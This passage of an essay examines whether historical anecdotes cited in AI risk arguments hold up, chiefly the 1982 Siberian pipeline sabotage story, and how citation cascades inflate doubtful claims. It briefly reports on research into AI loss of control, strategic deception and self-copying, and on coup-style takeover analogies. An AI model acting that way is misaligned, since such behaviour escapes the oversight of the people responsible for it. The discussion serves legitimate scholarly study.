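# The reliability of famous historical anecdotes used as evidence in AI risk arguments

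## What a historical anecdote is asked to prove

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often include historical anecdotes. Writers say that American intelligence blew up a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 with doctored software, that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov prevented a nuclear war in 1983 by disbelieving his computers, and that the Stuxnet computer worm crippled Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Some of these stories are well documented. Others are broadly true but have been exaggerated in retelling, and the pipeline explosion may never have happened.

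An anecdote is a short account of a single past event, told to support or illustrate a general claim. The event is also a precedent when a writer offers it as a reason to expect something similar. It helps to identify what the writer wants the story to prove before checking the records, because a true story can settle one question and be useless for another.

### Why writers on AI turn to the past

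The worst outcomes that people fear from AI have not happened, so nobody can count them or study their causes. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 independent experts report that some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, now have robust evidence. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. One such risk is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The experts judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Policymakers therefore face what the experts call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may impose useless or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive proof may leave society exposed.

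The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already demonstrated the danger of nuclear weapons when states laid the foundations of today's nuclear order in the mid-1950s, as RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* points out. AI has had no comparable event, so writers borrow from other fields, most of all from the nuclear field. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 scholarly works that draw on it for lessons about governing AI. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that people already use answers to the question "What is AI like?" to justify proposals for governing it.

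Using historical cases as evidence about AI risk is reasonable in principle. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends comparison with past cases as a form of evidence, alongside simulation and adversarial testing, and observes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. That example slightly overstates the case for historical stories, because the prediction about the bomb comes from physics. A historical case doesn't come with a theory, so anyone who cites one still has to argue that the old case and the new one work alike.

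### Six jobs for an anecdote

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a historical precedent for every one of six dangers. Biological weapons get the anthrax letters of 2001, cyberattack gets Stuxnet, and a sudden AI takeover gets the Chilean military coup of 1973. The 2010 "Flash Crash" on the American stock market stands for gradual loss of control, the damage to the ozone layer for environmental harm, and the Cold War for geopolitical conflict. It is an odd assortment, and the events cannot all be evidence in the same way. Writers use anecdotes for at least six different jobs:

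- To prove an existence claim, the claim that something has happened at least once and so is possible: the anthrax letters, which killed five people and infected 17 others, prove that someone with the right skills and equipment can kill with a biological weapon sent by post.
- To show a mechanism, the steps by which one thing leads to another: Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to show how pressure for frequent launches can lead an organisation to ignore warnings about a faulty seal.
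- To give a frequency: Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that history "is filled with examples" of military mistakes that led to killings and to the brink of war.
- To give the size of an effect: *The California Report* recalls that the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988, compromised 5–10% of all internet-connected machines within a day.
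- To support a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different: Fujimoto and Benz cite Petrov as a prominent example of human control that "was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear war".
- To illustrate, which means making an idea vivid without proving it: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI will sooner or later cause its own Chernobyl-style catastrophe, as Landymore reported in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (2026).

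An existence claim is the easiest of these to support, because one real case is enough, even if most of its reported details are wrong. The anthrax letters would support such a claim equally well if they had killed three people instead of five.

Showing a mechanism takes more evidence, because somebody must have traced the causes. Challenger can serve as evidence of a mechanism because the Rogers Commission investigated the disaster and recorded both the ignored warnings and the pressure to launch. To show how often something happens, a writer needs a count and something to divide it by, such as years of operation or the number of occasions on which a mistake could have led to war. Fujimoto and Benz supply neither, so their sentence supports "more than once" but doesn't establish whether such mistakes are common. To show the size of an effect, a writer needs a measurement. The percentage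 given for the Morris worm depends on how many machines it infected and how many were on the internet in 1988, so an error in either number changes it.

Counterfactual claims are the hardest to prove, since nobody can observe the alternative, but some are harder than others. Chin and colleagues argue that if the Titanic had carried enough lifeboats and the crew had evacuated it promptly, the passengers would probably all have reached New York. Few people would dispute that, because the link between more lifeboat seats and more survivors is direct and well understood. It is harder to show that one officer's report would have led to a nuclear war, because that depends on decisions that several other people never had to make.

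An illustration is risky because it needs almost no evidence. Hinton's warning would be just as strong if Chernobyl had never happened. But a listener who hears the name may form a belief about how large or how likely the AI disaster will be, even though nobody has argued for that belief.

The Flash Crash supports some claims better than others. On 6 May 2010, leading American stock indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, and almost $1 trillion in market value disappeared during the fall. According to Chin, federal investigators traced the fall to a single very large order in stock-index contracts and to the selling by high-frequency trading algorithms that followed it. The crash is excellent evidence that interacting algorithms can produce a sudden failure, because it happened and an official inquiry describes the mechanism. The trillion-dollar figure needs care as a measure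 of size, because prices rebounded from that low within minutes. One crash also can't show how often such failures happen without a count of the occasions when one could have occurred.

Chin uses the crash differently, as the precedent for gradual loss of control, in which society comes to depend on AI systems until people lose their autonomy. Chin concedes that nobody lost their autonomy or their life in the crash, but argues that automated trading spread over years before the market collapsed in minutes, so slow entrenchment can end in sudden failure. This is fair up to a point, but people fear gradual loss of control because they might never recover from it, and the market recovered in less than half an hour.

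A failed plan can also be good evidence for some claims. After the Second World War, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which nations would have handed atomic technology to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz observes that researchers use the episode to show that governments can take radical proposals seriously, which requires only the record of the proposal and the debate. The episode is no evidence that such a plan can succeed. It is also only one case of such a plan failing, and the failure has several possible causes, including Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and Soviet suspicion of American dominance.

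### Three faults, and the sources that expose them

Sometimes the event did not happen. The Siberian pipeline explosion is the leading suspect among the stories that writers on AI repeat.

Sometimes the event happened but people have embellished it, most mildly by dropping a qualification. Chin writes that Stuxnet "reportedly caused" the damage and decommissioning of 1000 centrifuges. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks on industrial systems, keeps the original estimate's qualifications, saying the worm "may have damaged up to approximately 1,000".

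Sometimes the event happened exactly as told but does not support the conclusion. This fault is the easiest to miss because checking the facts will not reveal it. On 11 September 1973, for example, the Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende, whose coalition had increased its vote six months earlier, and 17 years of dictatorship followed. Chin uses the coup to show that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful entity with different aims. The coup does show that this can happen, but the Chilean armed forces already had the country's weapons. Whether an AI system could reach a comparable position is the point in dispute, and Chin says only that it is "conceivable" that an AI could orchestrate something similar through remote coordination.

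A difference between a historical precedent and AI disqualifies the precedent as evidence only when the argument depends on the feature that differs. The forum essay *Analysis of Key AI Analogies* argues that no precedent closely matches AI across the 50 or more features that matter for governing it. If every mismatch disqualified a precedent, none would be left.

Checking an anecdote's sources can reveal whether the event was invented or embellished. The anecdote's first source is the earliest account from someone who claims to know of the event, and later accounts depend on it. A contemporaneous record is a document, measurement or report made at the time of the event. Sources are independent if they did not learn of the event from one another or from the same third source, so five newspapers that all rely on one retired official count as one source.

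The history of tobacco, which *The California Report* also uses, shows how records made at the time can correct a misleading public account. In 1954 cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed how uncertain the dangers of smoking were. Internal company documents record that their own research had confirmed the harm. A historian with only the public statements would wrongly conclude that the companies were unsure about it. Records made at the time can also be wrong or self-serving, and Hatz repeats a warning from earlier scholars that the surviving nuclear record may be biased.

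### How far a story should move a reader

Suppose the story is true and relevant. How much more confident should a reader become? The standard tool is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule for using it works on odds, which compare the chances for a claim with the chances against it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

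A reader who gives a claim a 10% chance puts the odds at 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises those odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

Evidence can make a claim more likely and still leave it probably false. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are true, and that a certain kind of evidence turns up for 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. The evidence then accompanies 6 true claims and 18 false ones, so a claim with this evidence has a 25% chance of being true, up from 10%.

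The same rule applies to whether an event happened, and it explains why historians care whether witnesses are independent. Suppose a historian starts with odds of 1 to 9 that an alleged explosion took place, then finds a witness whose testimony is three times as probable if it did than if it didn't. The odds rise to 1 to 3. A second witness of the same quality, who learned of the explosion separately, raises them to even. If the second witness only heard about it from the first, the second testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 3.

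The Chilean coup also has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about AI takeover, because it was exactly as probable if takeover is feasible as if it is not. A milder version of this problem affects any story chosen for being striking. A writer with all of history to search can find a dramatic example for nearly any claim, true or false, so the existence of an example is weaker evidence than it seems.

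### When the story turns out to be false

If a story that moved a reader from 10% to 25% proves to be an invention, the reader should divide the odds by 3, from 1:3 back to 1:9, which returns the probability to 10%. It does not fall to zero, because the reader's other reasons for believing the general claim remain. For example, even if no one used software to blow up a pipeline in 1982, there is other evidence that software can wreck industrial machinery. Stuxnet did so, and *Cyber security of OT networks* reports that a later attack did the same at a German steel mill.

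The distinction between weak evidence and a false claim also applies to research on AI itself. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. They stress that the rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. They also stress that it was low mainly because the experiments were artificial, rather than because the experiments had shown the dangers to be absent.

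The false story is still a problem, because a reader who stays at 25% after learning that it was invented holds a belief two and a half times as strong as the evidence supports. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to remember a conclusion long after they have forgotten what convinced them. The error is largest when the belief rested mostly on the story. Someone who had barely considered the claim before hearing the story, and has seen no other evidence since, should return to their original estimate. They also have some reason to recheck anything else they heard from the same person, who evidently did not check this story.

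## Finding the first source: the 1982 Siberian pipeline explosion

Nearly every version of the pipeline story goes back to Thomas Reed's memoir *At the Abyss*, published in March 2004, some 22 years after the event. Reed, a former Secretary of the US Air Force, worked on President Reagan's National Security Council staff from January 1982 to June 1983.

### The story as Reed told it

The passage appears in Nextgov's *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004). It begins with Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Vetrov worked in the section that evaluated stolen Western technology, and he passed its documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. On 19 July 1981 President Mitterrand told Reagan about him at a summit in Ottawa, and the documents reached the CIA in August. They included a list of technology the KGB still hoped to get.

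Gus Weiss, a colleague of Reed's on the council staff, proposed giving the Soviets what they wanted, with faults built in. Reagan approved the plan in January 1982.

According to Reed, the Soviets wanted software to run the valves, compressors and storage facilities of a new pipeline that would carry gas from the Urengoi field in Siberia to buyers in the West. The United States refused to sell it, so the KGB sent an operative to steal it from a Canadian supplier. American intelligence knew about the plan and, with the help of some Canadians, altered the software before it was stolen. The software ran the pipeline well for a while, then reset the pump speeds and valves, which raised the pressure far above what the joints and welds could stand.

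Reed calls the result "the most monumental nonnuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". He writes that American infrared satellites detected it and that NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, feared a missile launch. The Air Force's chief of intelligence estimated the explosion at 3 kilotons, equivalent to 3,000 tons of TNT, but was puzzled that satellites had not detected the electromagnetic pulse that a nuclear explosion would have produced. Weiss then came down the hall and told his colleagues not to worry.

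### Who told Reed

Reed witnessed the alarm in the White House but not the sabotage. *Explosive Cold War Trojan has lessons for Open Source exporters*, which The Register published just after his book came out, reports that he had no direct part in the operation and did not know about the doctored software until he began researching the book. Reed writes that Weiss took another 20 years to tell him why nobody had needed to worry. He drew the account from Weiss's unpublished notes and says that no memoranda recorded the project.

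Weiss is therefore the first source for the sabotage, and Reed's repetition adds no independent support. Nobody could question Weiss once the story was public, because he died in November 2003.

William Safire, a newspaper columnist and former colleague of Weiss, told the story a month before Reed's book came out, in a column that the Taipei Times (2004) carried. But he was quoting the book, so searching for the earliest publication would lead to the wrong person.

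People cite Reed as a source for the sabotage, but by 2010 he no longer vouched for it. The journalist Kim Zetter interviewed him that October for her book *Countdown to Zero Day*, and a forum user quotes the exchange in a long reply to dont_shog_me_bro (2019), in *Did the CIA blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982*. Reed still remembered "a great event that puzzled the intelligence community". But when asked whether doctored software had caused a pipeline explosion, he told Zetter, "Whether it was true or not I do not know."

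### What Weiss published in 1996

Weiss wrote about the operation under his own name in 1996, eight years before Reed did. His article *The Farewell Dossier*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how American agencies slipped altered products to the KGB's technology collectors. His only reference to a sabotaged pipeline is that "flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline". Turbines drive the compressors that push gas along. Weiss doesn't mention pipeline software, a Canadian company or an explosion.

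The two accounts differ in other ways too:

| | Weiss, 1996 | Reed, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| When Weiss took the plan to CIA director William Casey | January 1982 | December 1981 |
| What the Soviets received for a gas pipeline | Flawed turbines | Altered control software |
| What happened to the pipeline | Not stated | A 3-kiloton explosion |
| What disrupted Soviet factories | Defective plans | "Pseudosoftware" |
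| Whether the Soviets found out | Never | Yes, in time |

The difference in dates is trivial, and anyone might make that mistake after 20 years. More importantly, Reed twice mentions software where Weiss wrote about something else. Weiss's private notes may have covered both the turbines and the software, in which case the two versions are compatible. But although Reed relied on Weiss, he contradicts him on whether the Soviets ever noticed.

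The explosion's absence from Weiss's article counts against the story less than it first seems to, because the CIA might have kept him from publishing it. Suppose there was a 70% chance that secrecy would have kept a real explosion out of the article. An explosion that never happened would be absent in any case, so the omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, and a reader who thought the story as likely true as false should drop from 50% to about 41%. The 70% is a guess, and it may be too high, because a real explosion would have been Weiss's best material. He ended the article by hoping that historians would give Farewell a footnote in the history of how the Cold War ended.

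### The explosion that the KGB remembered

Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in Siberia's Tyumen region in 1982, called Reed's account "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He did remember an explosion in April 1982, about 50 kilometres from Tobolsk.

Pchelintsev said that a government commission had blamed the builders for putting no bend in the pipe to let it expand and contract, and for not weighting it down in marshy ground. On a warm day the pipe expanded and rose out of the swamp. As it cooled that night it shrank and snapped, and a spark lit the gas. The fire spread to a parallel pipeline 12 metres away. Pilots saw the fire and reported it to Tyumen airport. Nobody was hurt, and the industrial city of Chelyabinsk lost its gas supply for a day.

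The cause is believable. In 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Damages Siberian Gas Pipeline* reported that the Soviet news agency Tass had blamed a sharp drop in temperature for a later explosion near the Siberian city of Norilsk, which destroyed two and a half miles of pipe.

Sceptics have garbled Pchelintsev's denial, so it is worth reading in the original. Zetter writes that Pchelintsev denied any explosion had happened in the region, but then describes the April explosion he reported. The historian David Painter, whose comments also appear in the replies to dont_shog_me_bro, says that the Moscow newspaper blamed "operator error". But Pchelintsev blamed the pipeline's builders and did not mention its operators.

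The timing makes it very hard to believe that the April explosion is the one Reed had in mind and that only its cause is in dispute. Reagan approved the plan in January, and Reed writes that shipments began "within a few months". The KGB then had to get the software to Siberia, engineers had to install it, and it had to run without trouble for a while. April is too early for all of this. The April fire is also poor evidence that a second, sabotaged pipeline exploded later in the year. Soviet pipeline accidents were common enough that investigators would expect to find one in 1982 whether or not the CIA had done anything.

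Sources also disagree about when the sabotage happened. Reed's published passage gives no date, but he told a reporter that it was the summer of 1982, according to a Washington Post story reprinted as The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*. The political scientist Thomas Rid puts it in June, and the National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) puts it "around Halloween". These dates are too far apart to be explained by rounding, so a historian with access to the satellite logs would not know which month to search.

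### Which pipeline, and which computers

Reed describes the pipeline as the one that would earn the Soviet Union hard currency by supplying gas to the West. But according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, the Soviets were only beginning to build that line in 1982. Welders had finished laying the pipe by July 1983, and the first gas reached Europe in January 1984, according to *The CIA Says it Blew up a Russian Gas Pipeline in 1982*. That essay is a polemic against American policy and should be read with care, but on this point it cites a CIA report from August 1982, which gave 1984 as the date for completing the pipelaying. The CIA's analysts would have known whether the pipeline existed even if they knew nothing of a secret operation.

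The American government wanted the project to fail. On 18 June 1982 it extended its sanctions to foreign companies supplying equipment for the line. This gives the Americans a motive for the sabotage Reed describes, but it also counts against his timing, since the sanctions were meant to stop the Soviets from building the pipeline he says had blown up.

A defender could reply that Reed named the wrong pipeline. Other lines were already carrying gas from Urengoi in 1982, including the two that burned near Tobolsk. An explosion on one of those lines would be possible, but it would fit poorly with other parts of Reed's account. The domestic lines did not earn hard currency from the West, and Reed says the stolen software was for the new system.

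Computers may also not have run Soviet pipelines at all. V. D. Zakhmatov, an explosives specialist, says he spent 250 days a year from 1980 to 1982 repairing damaged gas pipelines between Ufa and Tyumen. In a 2011 article with two co-authors, he says that operators controlled the lines mostly by hand, and that relief valves along the pipe would have let out excess pressure whatever the main control system did. He says he had worked on all the major accidents of those years and had never heard of this one.

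Painter cites an unnamed Soviet scientist who worked on pipeline safety in the 1980s, and the polemical essay cites a "Russian gas pipeline engineer" whose remarks about valves and explosions closely match Zakhmatov's. Both are very likely Zakhmatov himself, so these citations probably add no independent evidence against the story.

Zakhmatov may also have overstated his case in saying that computer control came to Soviet pipelines only at the end of the 1990s. By 1982 the French company Thomson-CSF had won a contract to supply a computerised control system for the export line. According to the essay, the company finished installing it in 1991. If so, Reed was right that the Soviets wanted such a system but wrong that they had one working in 1982.

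A weaker objection is that nobody could have hidden destructive code in the simple software of the time. It reappears in a review of Rid's book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* in Inside Story, an Australian magazine. Small programs are easier to inspect, but a thief may get only the machine code, which is hard to read at any length. Rid's better objection concerns what the Soviets did find. Nikolai Brusnitsin, a general who helped run the Soviet commission on technical security, published a short book describing tracking devices in imported equipment, hidden units that relayed data, and a virus in a computer that a West German firm had sold to a Soviet shoe factory. Brusnitsin was evidently willing to publicise Western sabotage, but Rid reports nothing about a pipeline in Brusnitsin's book.

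### Could a gas pipeline produce three kilotons?

Three kilotons sounds like far too much for a burst pipe. It isn't, if the question is only how much energy the gas contains:

1. One kiloton is 4.18 terajoules, so three kilotons is about 12.6 terajoules.
2. A cubic metre of natural gas at ordinary pressure releases about 36 megajoules when it burns. Reaching 12.6 terajoules therefore takes about 350,000 cubic metres.
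3. A kilometre of pipe 1.4 metres wide encloses about 1,540 cubic metres. At 75 times atmospheric pressure, it holds 75 times that volume of gas, or about 115,000 cubic metres measured at ordinary pressure. Real gas packs roughly 15% more tightly than this simple rule predicts, which brings the total to about 133,000.
4. Dividing 350,000 by 133,000 gives about 2.6 kilometres of pipe.

The accident near Norilsk destroyed about 4 kilometres of pipe, though that pipe may have been narrower. So the energy content does not refute Reed's account.

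The speed of release is a much bigger problem. TNT needs no air and detonates almost instantly. Natural gas burns only when mixed with about ten times its own volume of air, so 350,000 cubic metres of gas would need about 3.5 million cubic metres of air. Gas that catches fire as it escapes from a broken pipe burns as it meets the air, in a tall flame that can last for many minutes. *Gas Pipeline Blast Near Omsk Forces Industrial Shutdowns* (The Moscow Times, 2025) describes how commuters at a bus stop heard a loud blast and saw flames shoot up in the distance when a large underground gas line failed near the Siberian city in November 2025. Gas burning this way would produce a huge fire rather than a three-kiloton blast. If 12.6 terajoules of gas burned over five minutes, it would give off heat at 42 gigawatts, about the electrical output of 40 large power stations.

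A blast would require most of the gas to escape without catching fire, mix with air in the right proportions, and then ignite all at once. Natural gas is mostly methane, which is lighter than air and tends to rise and disperse. Zakhmatov goes further and says that a three-kiloton gas explosion in open country is impossible, because wind and weather limit how large an explosive cloud can grow. Reed's figure could be wrong even if such an explosion is possible. Infrared satellites detect heat, so Reed could be right that one recorded a great fire even if the Air Force greatly overestimated the blast.

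### The missing records

Weiss would have objected to dismissing the story for lack of evidence. In the early 1970s he suspected that the Soviets were stealing Western technology on a large scale. Intelligence officials told him there was no evidence of it, but Vetrov's documents later proved him right. He complained in his article that "having no evidence does not mean it is not true".

But missing evidence counts for more when an event should have left some, and an explosion visible from space would be hard to miss even if the sabotage behind it was secret. According to Reed, satellite operators, NORAD, Air Force intelligence and the White House staff all reacted to it. He says nobody wrote memoranda about the project, which may explain why there are no papers about the sabotage, but not why there are none about the alarm among people who knew nothing of the project.

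The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, looked for such a record, found none and filed requests for more. Rid found no press reports of the explosion from 1982 either, although newspapers did report other Soviet pipeline accidents in the early 1980s. *Cyber Attack* (2014), a blog post on the history of such operations, cites the lack of any corroborating witness to so large an explosion as its reason for doubt. The polemical essay compares the reported blast with the 1917 explosion in Halifax harbour, Canada, which was also about three kilotons and broke windows 50 miles away. The comparison proves less than the essay suggests because the Siberian wilderness has few windows, but seismic or air-pressure instruments could have detected such a blast from far away.

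Some of the American records may still be secret. Suppose, again for illustration, that a real explosion of this kind had a one-in-four chance of leaving no public record by now. The lack of records would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.25, enough to lower a reader's confidence from 50% to 20%. A declassified NORAD log could reverse much of that drop for the claim that something exploded, but it would add little support to the claim that Canadian software caused it.

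### Who had reasons to shade the truth

All the main witnesses had something to gain. Reed was promoting a memoir, and he told an interviewer that one of the lessons of the Cold War was that "technology counts", which his story illustrates. The historian Gregg Herken, who reviewed the book in 2007, found it fascinating and forthright but noted that Reed had suggested, without evidence, that Russia might have secretly resumed nuclear testing. Reed said the CIA had approved publication of the details, but this is weak support because the agency reviews such books to protect secrets and does not vouch for their accuracy.

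Weiss had devised the programme, so he could take credit for its successes. He was also an expert in deception. He explained in his article that the plan would work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything they had stolen. A rumour of an exploding pipeline would have had the same effect, even without an explosion. But he had little reason left to spread such a rumour by the time he confided in Reed, since the Soviet Union no longer existed.

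Pchelintsev was responsible for security in the region, so successful sabotage there would have been his failure. His claim that crews rebuilt the damaged sections of two pipelines in a single day sounds like a boast. By his own account, the April accident stayed secret until 2004, so Soviet silence about another explosion is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Mikhail Leontyev, another KGB veteran defending his old employer, told the same newspaper that the service thoroughly checked the equipment it bought in secret.

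The two most useful statements went against the speaker's own interests, and both are evidence against sabotage. Pchelintsev admitted to shoddy Soviet construction and to an accident that the authorities had hidden, while Reed admitted that the most famous passage in his book might be untrue.

### What survives

Good evidence supports the existence of the programme to pass doctored technology to the Soviet Union. Weiss, who took part in it, described it in the CIA's journal, and the trade magazine *Aviation Week and Space Technology* had reported details in 1986. Leontyev confirmed that the KGB had undercover agents trying to obtain banned Western equipment. How much damage the programme did is less certain. Weiss says it had "great success", but he was judging a programme he had worked on.

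There is also decent evidence for a large gas fire in Siberia in April 1982, from a man in a position to know. The claim that altered software blew up a pipeline rests on what Weiss told Reed and wrote in his notes. Rid concluded in 2012 that the evidence was too "thin and questionable" for the explosion to count as a proven case of a logic bomb (hidden code that does damage when a set condition is met). That judgement still looks right, so although the story could be true, nobody should use it as proof.

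One explanation fits most of the testimony. American satellites may have detected the April fire, and Weiss may have calmed his colleagues because he knew or guessed that it was only burning gas. Two decades later, he or Reed could have combined that memory with the story of the doctored technology. This is conjecture, and it too would need records to support it.

### How writers on AI use the story

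Published work on AI seems to cite the explosion less often than its fame would suggest. Three searches of preprints and one of the web, in late 2026, found no text on AI security, chip security or AI governance that cites it. Four searches are not many, so such texts may well exist, but there is no sign that the field relies on the story.

The closest use is in a neighbouring field. *Architecture and Security of SCADA Systems* (2020) reviews the security of the computer systems that monitor and control industrial plants. Its table of past incidents lists the 1982 explosion as a malware attack that caused "Financial Loss, System Damage". The entry omits the doubts about whether the attack took place, so an AI researcher who borrowed it would not learn of them there.

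Writers on AI and chips have mostly used other examples. *AI Integrity* (2026), on the danger of someone secretly corrupting an AI model, opens with an invented scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives tamper with an American coding model so that software across the economy contains extra security holes. The scenario is clearly fictional and isn't presented as evidence. Chin and colleagues use Stuxnet to show that software can take over the controls of a physical process, and they say that its makers are not known to have used AI.

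Chip security also has doubtful anecdotes. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) surveys defences against malicious changes to chips. Its real-world cases include advanced radars that failed to detect jets, which led people to suspect tampering, and a European chip maker that anonymous American defence sources accused of building a remote "kill switch" into its chips. But the survey warns that details of such attacks are rarely public.

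A writer doesn't need the explosion to argue that a rival state might tamper with AI chips or models before they reach their users. In the same sentence that mentions the faulty turbines, Weiss also reports that doctored computer chips found their way into Soviet military equipment. He was a participant, and his published account is good evidence that an intelligence service has tried almost exactly this kind of tampering.

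## Mapping the retellings: how a doubtful story gathers citations

On 27 February 2004 the Washington Post ran the story of the Siberian explosion on its front page. The same day, a blogger wrote in *U.S. Fed Trojan-Horse Technology to Soviet Spies*, on Freedom to Tinker, that the Post's report "confirms a story told by William Safire several weeks ago". A reader commented, "Repetition != confirmation" ("!=" means "does not equal"), objecting that Safire and the Post were both echoing Thomas Reed's book.

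The reader had spotted the start of a citation cascade, which is the growth of a claim's apparent support through repetition, with no new evidence added. It usually goes like this:

1. A writer repeats a claim from a single source and names the source.
2. Later writers repeat the claim and leave out qualifications such as "according to a new memoir".
3. Somebody finds two of these accounts and cites one as confirmation of the other.
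4. Readers see a long list of citations and count each one as a witness.

A doubtful claim can gather citations without anyone lying. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced a popular estimate of how much of the world lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence for the figure. They found 76 academic articles that cited the estimate, and other works had cited those articles 4,125 times. Some writers gave no source, and some had changed the number.

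Ordinary careless errors accumulate as writers cite one another. *MyCites* describes a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the claim at all. If such errors occur independently at that rate, a chain of ten citations has only a 47% chance of containing none.

### Why careful people copy one another

Copying can be reasonable for each person who does it and still mislead everyone. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled people who face the same decision one after another in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind their choices. An informational cascade begins when the sensible choice no longer depends on a person's own evidence.

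Suppose four newspaper editors decide in turn whether to print a story that is as likely to be true as false. Each makes one private inquiry, which gives the correct answer 75% of the time. An answer that supports the story therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, and one that contradicts it has a ratio of 1/3.

1. Anna's inquiry favours the story, so she prints it.
2. Ben's inquiry goes against the story. He can tell that Anna's must have favoured it, so the two cancel out. He tosses a coin, and it tells him to print.
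3. Carla's inquiry also goes against the story, but she sees that two papers have printed it. Anna's decision has a likelihood ratio of 3. Ben's is worth less because he may have tossed a coin: after Anna, he would print 87.5% of the time if the story were true and 62.5% if it were false, a ratio of 1.4. Carla multiplies 3 × 1.4 × 1/3 and gets odds of 1.4 to 1, or a 58% chance that the story is true. She prints it.
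4. Dan's inquiry goes against the story too. He knows that Carla would have printed it whatever she found, so her decision tells him nothing. He faces the same odds as Carla did, and he prints.

Every later editor reasons as Dan did and publishes the story. If the four had shared their findings, they would have seen one inquiry in favour of the story and three against, which puts the chance that it is true at 10%.

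This sequence is unlucky but not rare. By Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, about 19% of long sequences end in the wrong cascade even when each person's evidence is right 75% of the time. Nine people who pooled evidence of the same quality and voted would be wrong about 5% of the time.

The model's editors are better informed than real people. They know that most of the decisions they see carry no information, so one new piece of public evidence can easily change their minds. Real readers often can't tell who checked and who copied, and would count Carla and Dan as two more independent sources. Most people who retold the pipeline story also had no private evidence to set aside.

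### How a medical claim gained authority

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) mapped the citations between papers discussing the claim that muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres in patients with a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis. He found 242 such papers, with 675 citations among them.

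Four heavily cited papers, all from one laboratory, reported data supporting the claim. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers reported data that weakened or refuted the claim. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four favourable ones. The laboratory that produced those four also produced two of the unfavourable papers, and its researchers never again cited one of them, although they cited other data on β-amyloid 104 times.

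Greenberg named several ways in which citation had distorted the evidence:

- Citation bias is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim.
- Amplification is the use of papers with no data of their own, such as reviews, to support a claim about data.
- Citation diversion changes the meaning of the cited work. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, though it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.
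- Citation transmutation turns a hypothesis into a fact. The idea that β-amyloid builds up before other damage appears started as a suggestion, and later authors cited it as a finding.
- A dead end citation leads to a paper that doesn't address the point. Nine of the 37 citations for the idea that β-amyloid comes first were of this type.
- Back door invention presents conference abstracts, which may contain little method or data, as full peer-reviewed papers.

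Amplification had the largest effect on the numbers. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while supportive citation paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. A path is a chain of one or more citations between papers, so a few well-placed reviews can multiply the routes to the same data. One review lay on 63% of all paths. Critical citations grew to only 21, with 28 paths. Researchers had ignored the critical data, which nobody had rebutted.

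To test whether the neglect mattered, Greenberg built a simulated network in which everyone who supported the claim also cited the contrary findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities. This is good evidence that biased citation created the lopsided reputation, but he studied belief in the claim and did not test whether it was true.

He also pointed out that joining a cascade can help researchers win grants, because funders want a strong hypothesis grounded in current literature and a popular claim provides one. Eight of the nine successful American grant proposals he obtained contained biased or invented support. He had requested 27, and the nine he received seemed the most relevant to the claim, so they are not a random sample.

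### Debunkings spread in the same way

Stories that debunk a popular belief need the same scrutiny. Ole Bjørn Rekdal's 2014 paper on academic urban legends examines the claim that spinach owes its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point. Lusk's *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?* quotes the passage that opens Rekdal's paper. In it, K. Sune Larsson, writing in a medical journal in 1995, blames the decimal point for a tenfold overestimate of the iron content and cites a 1981 article by Hamblin.

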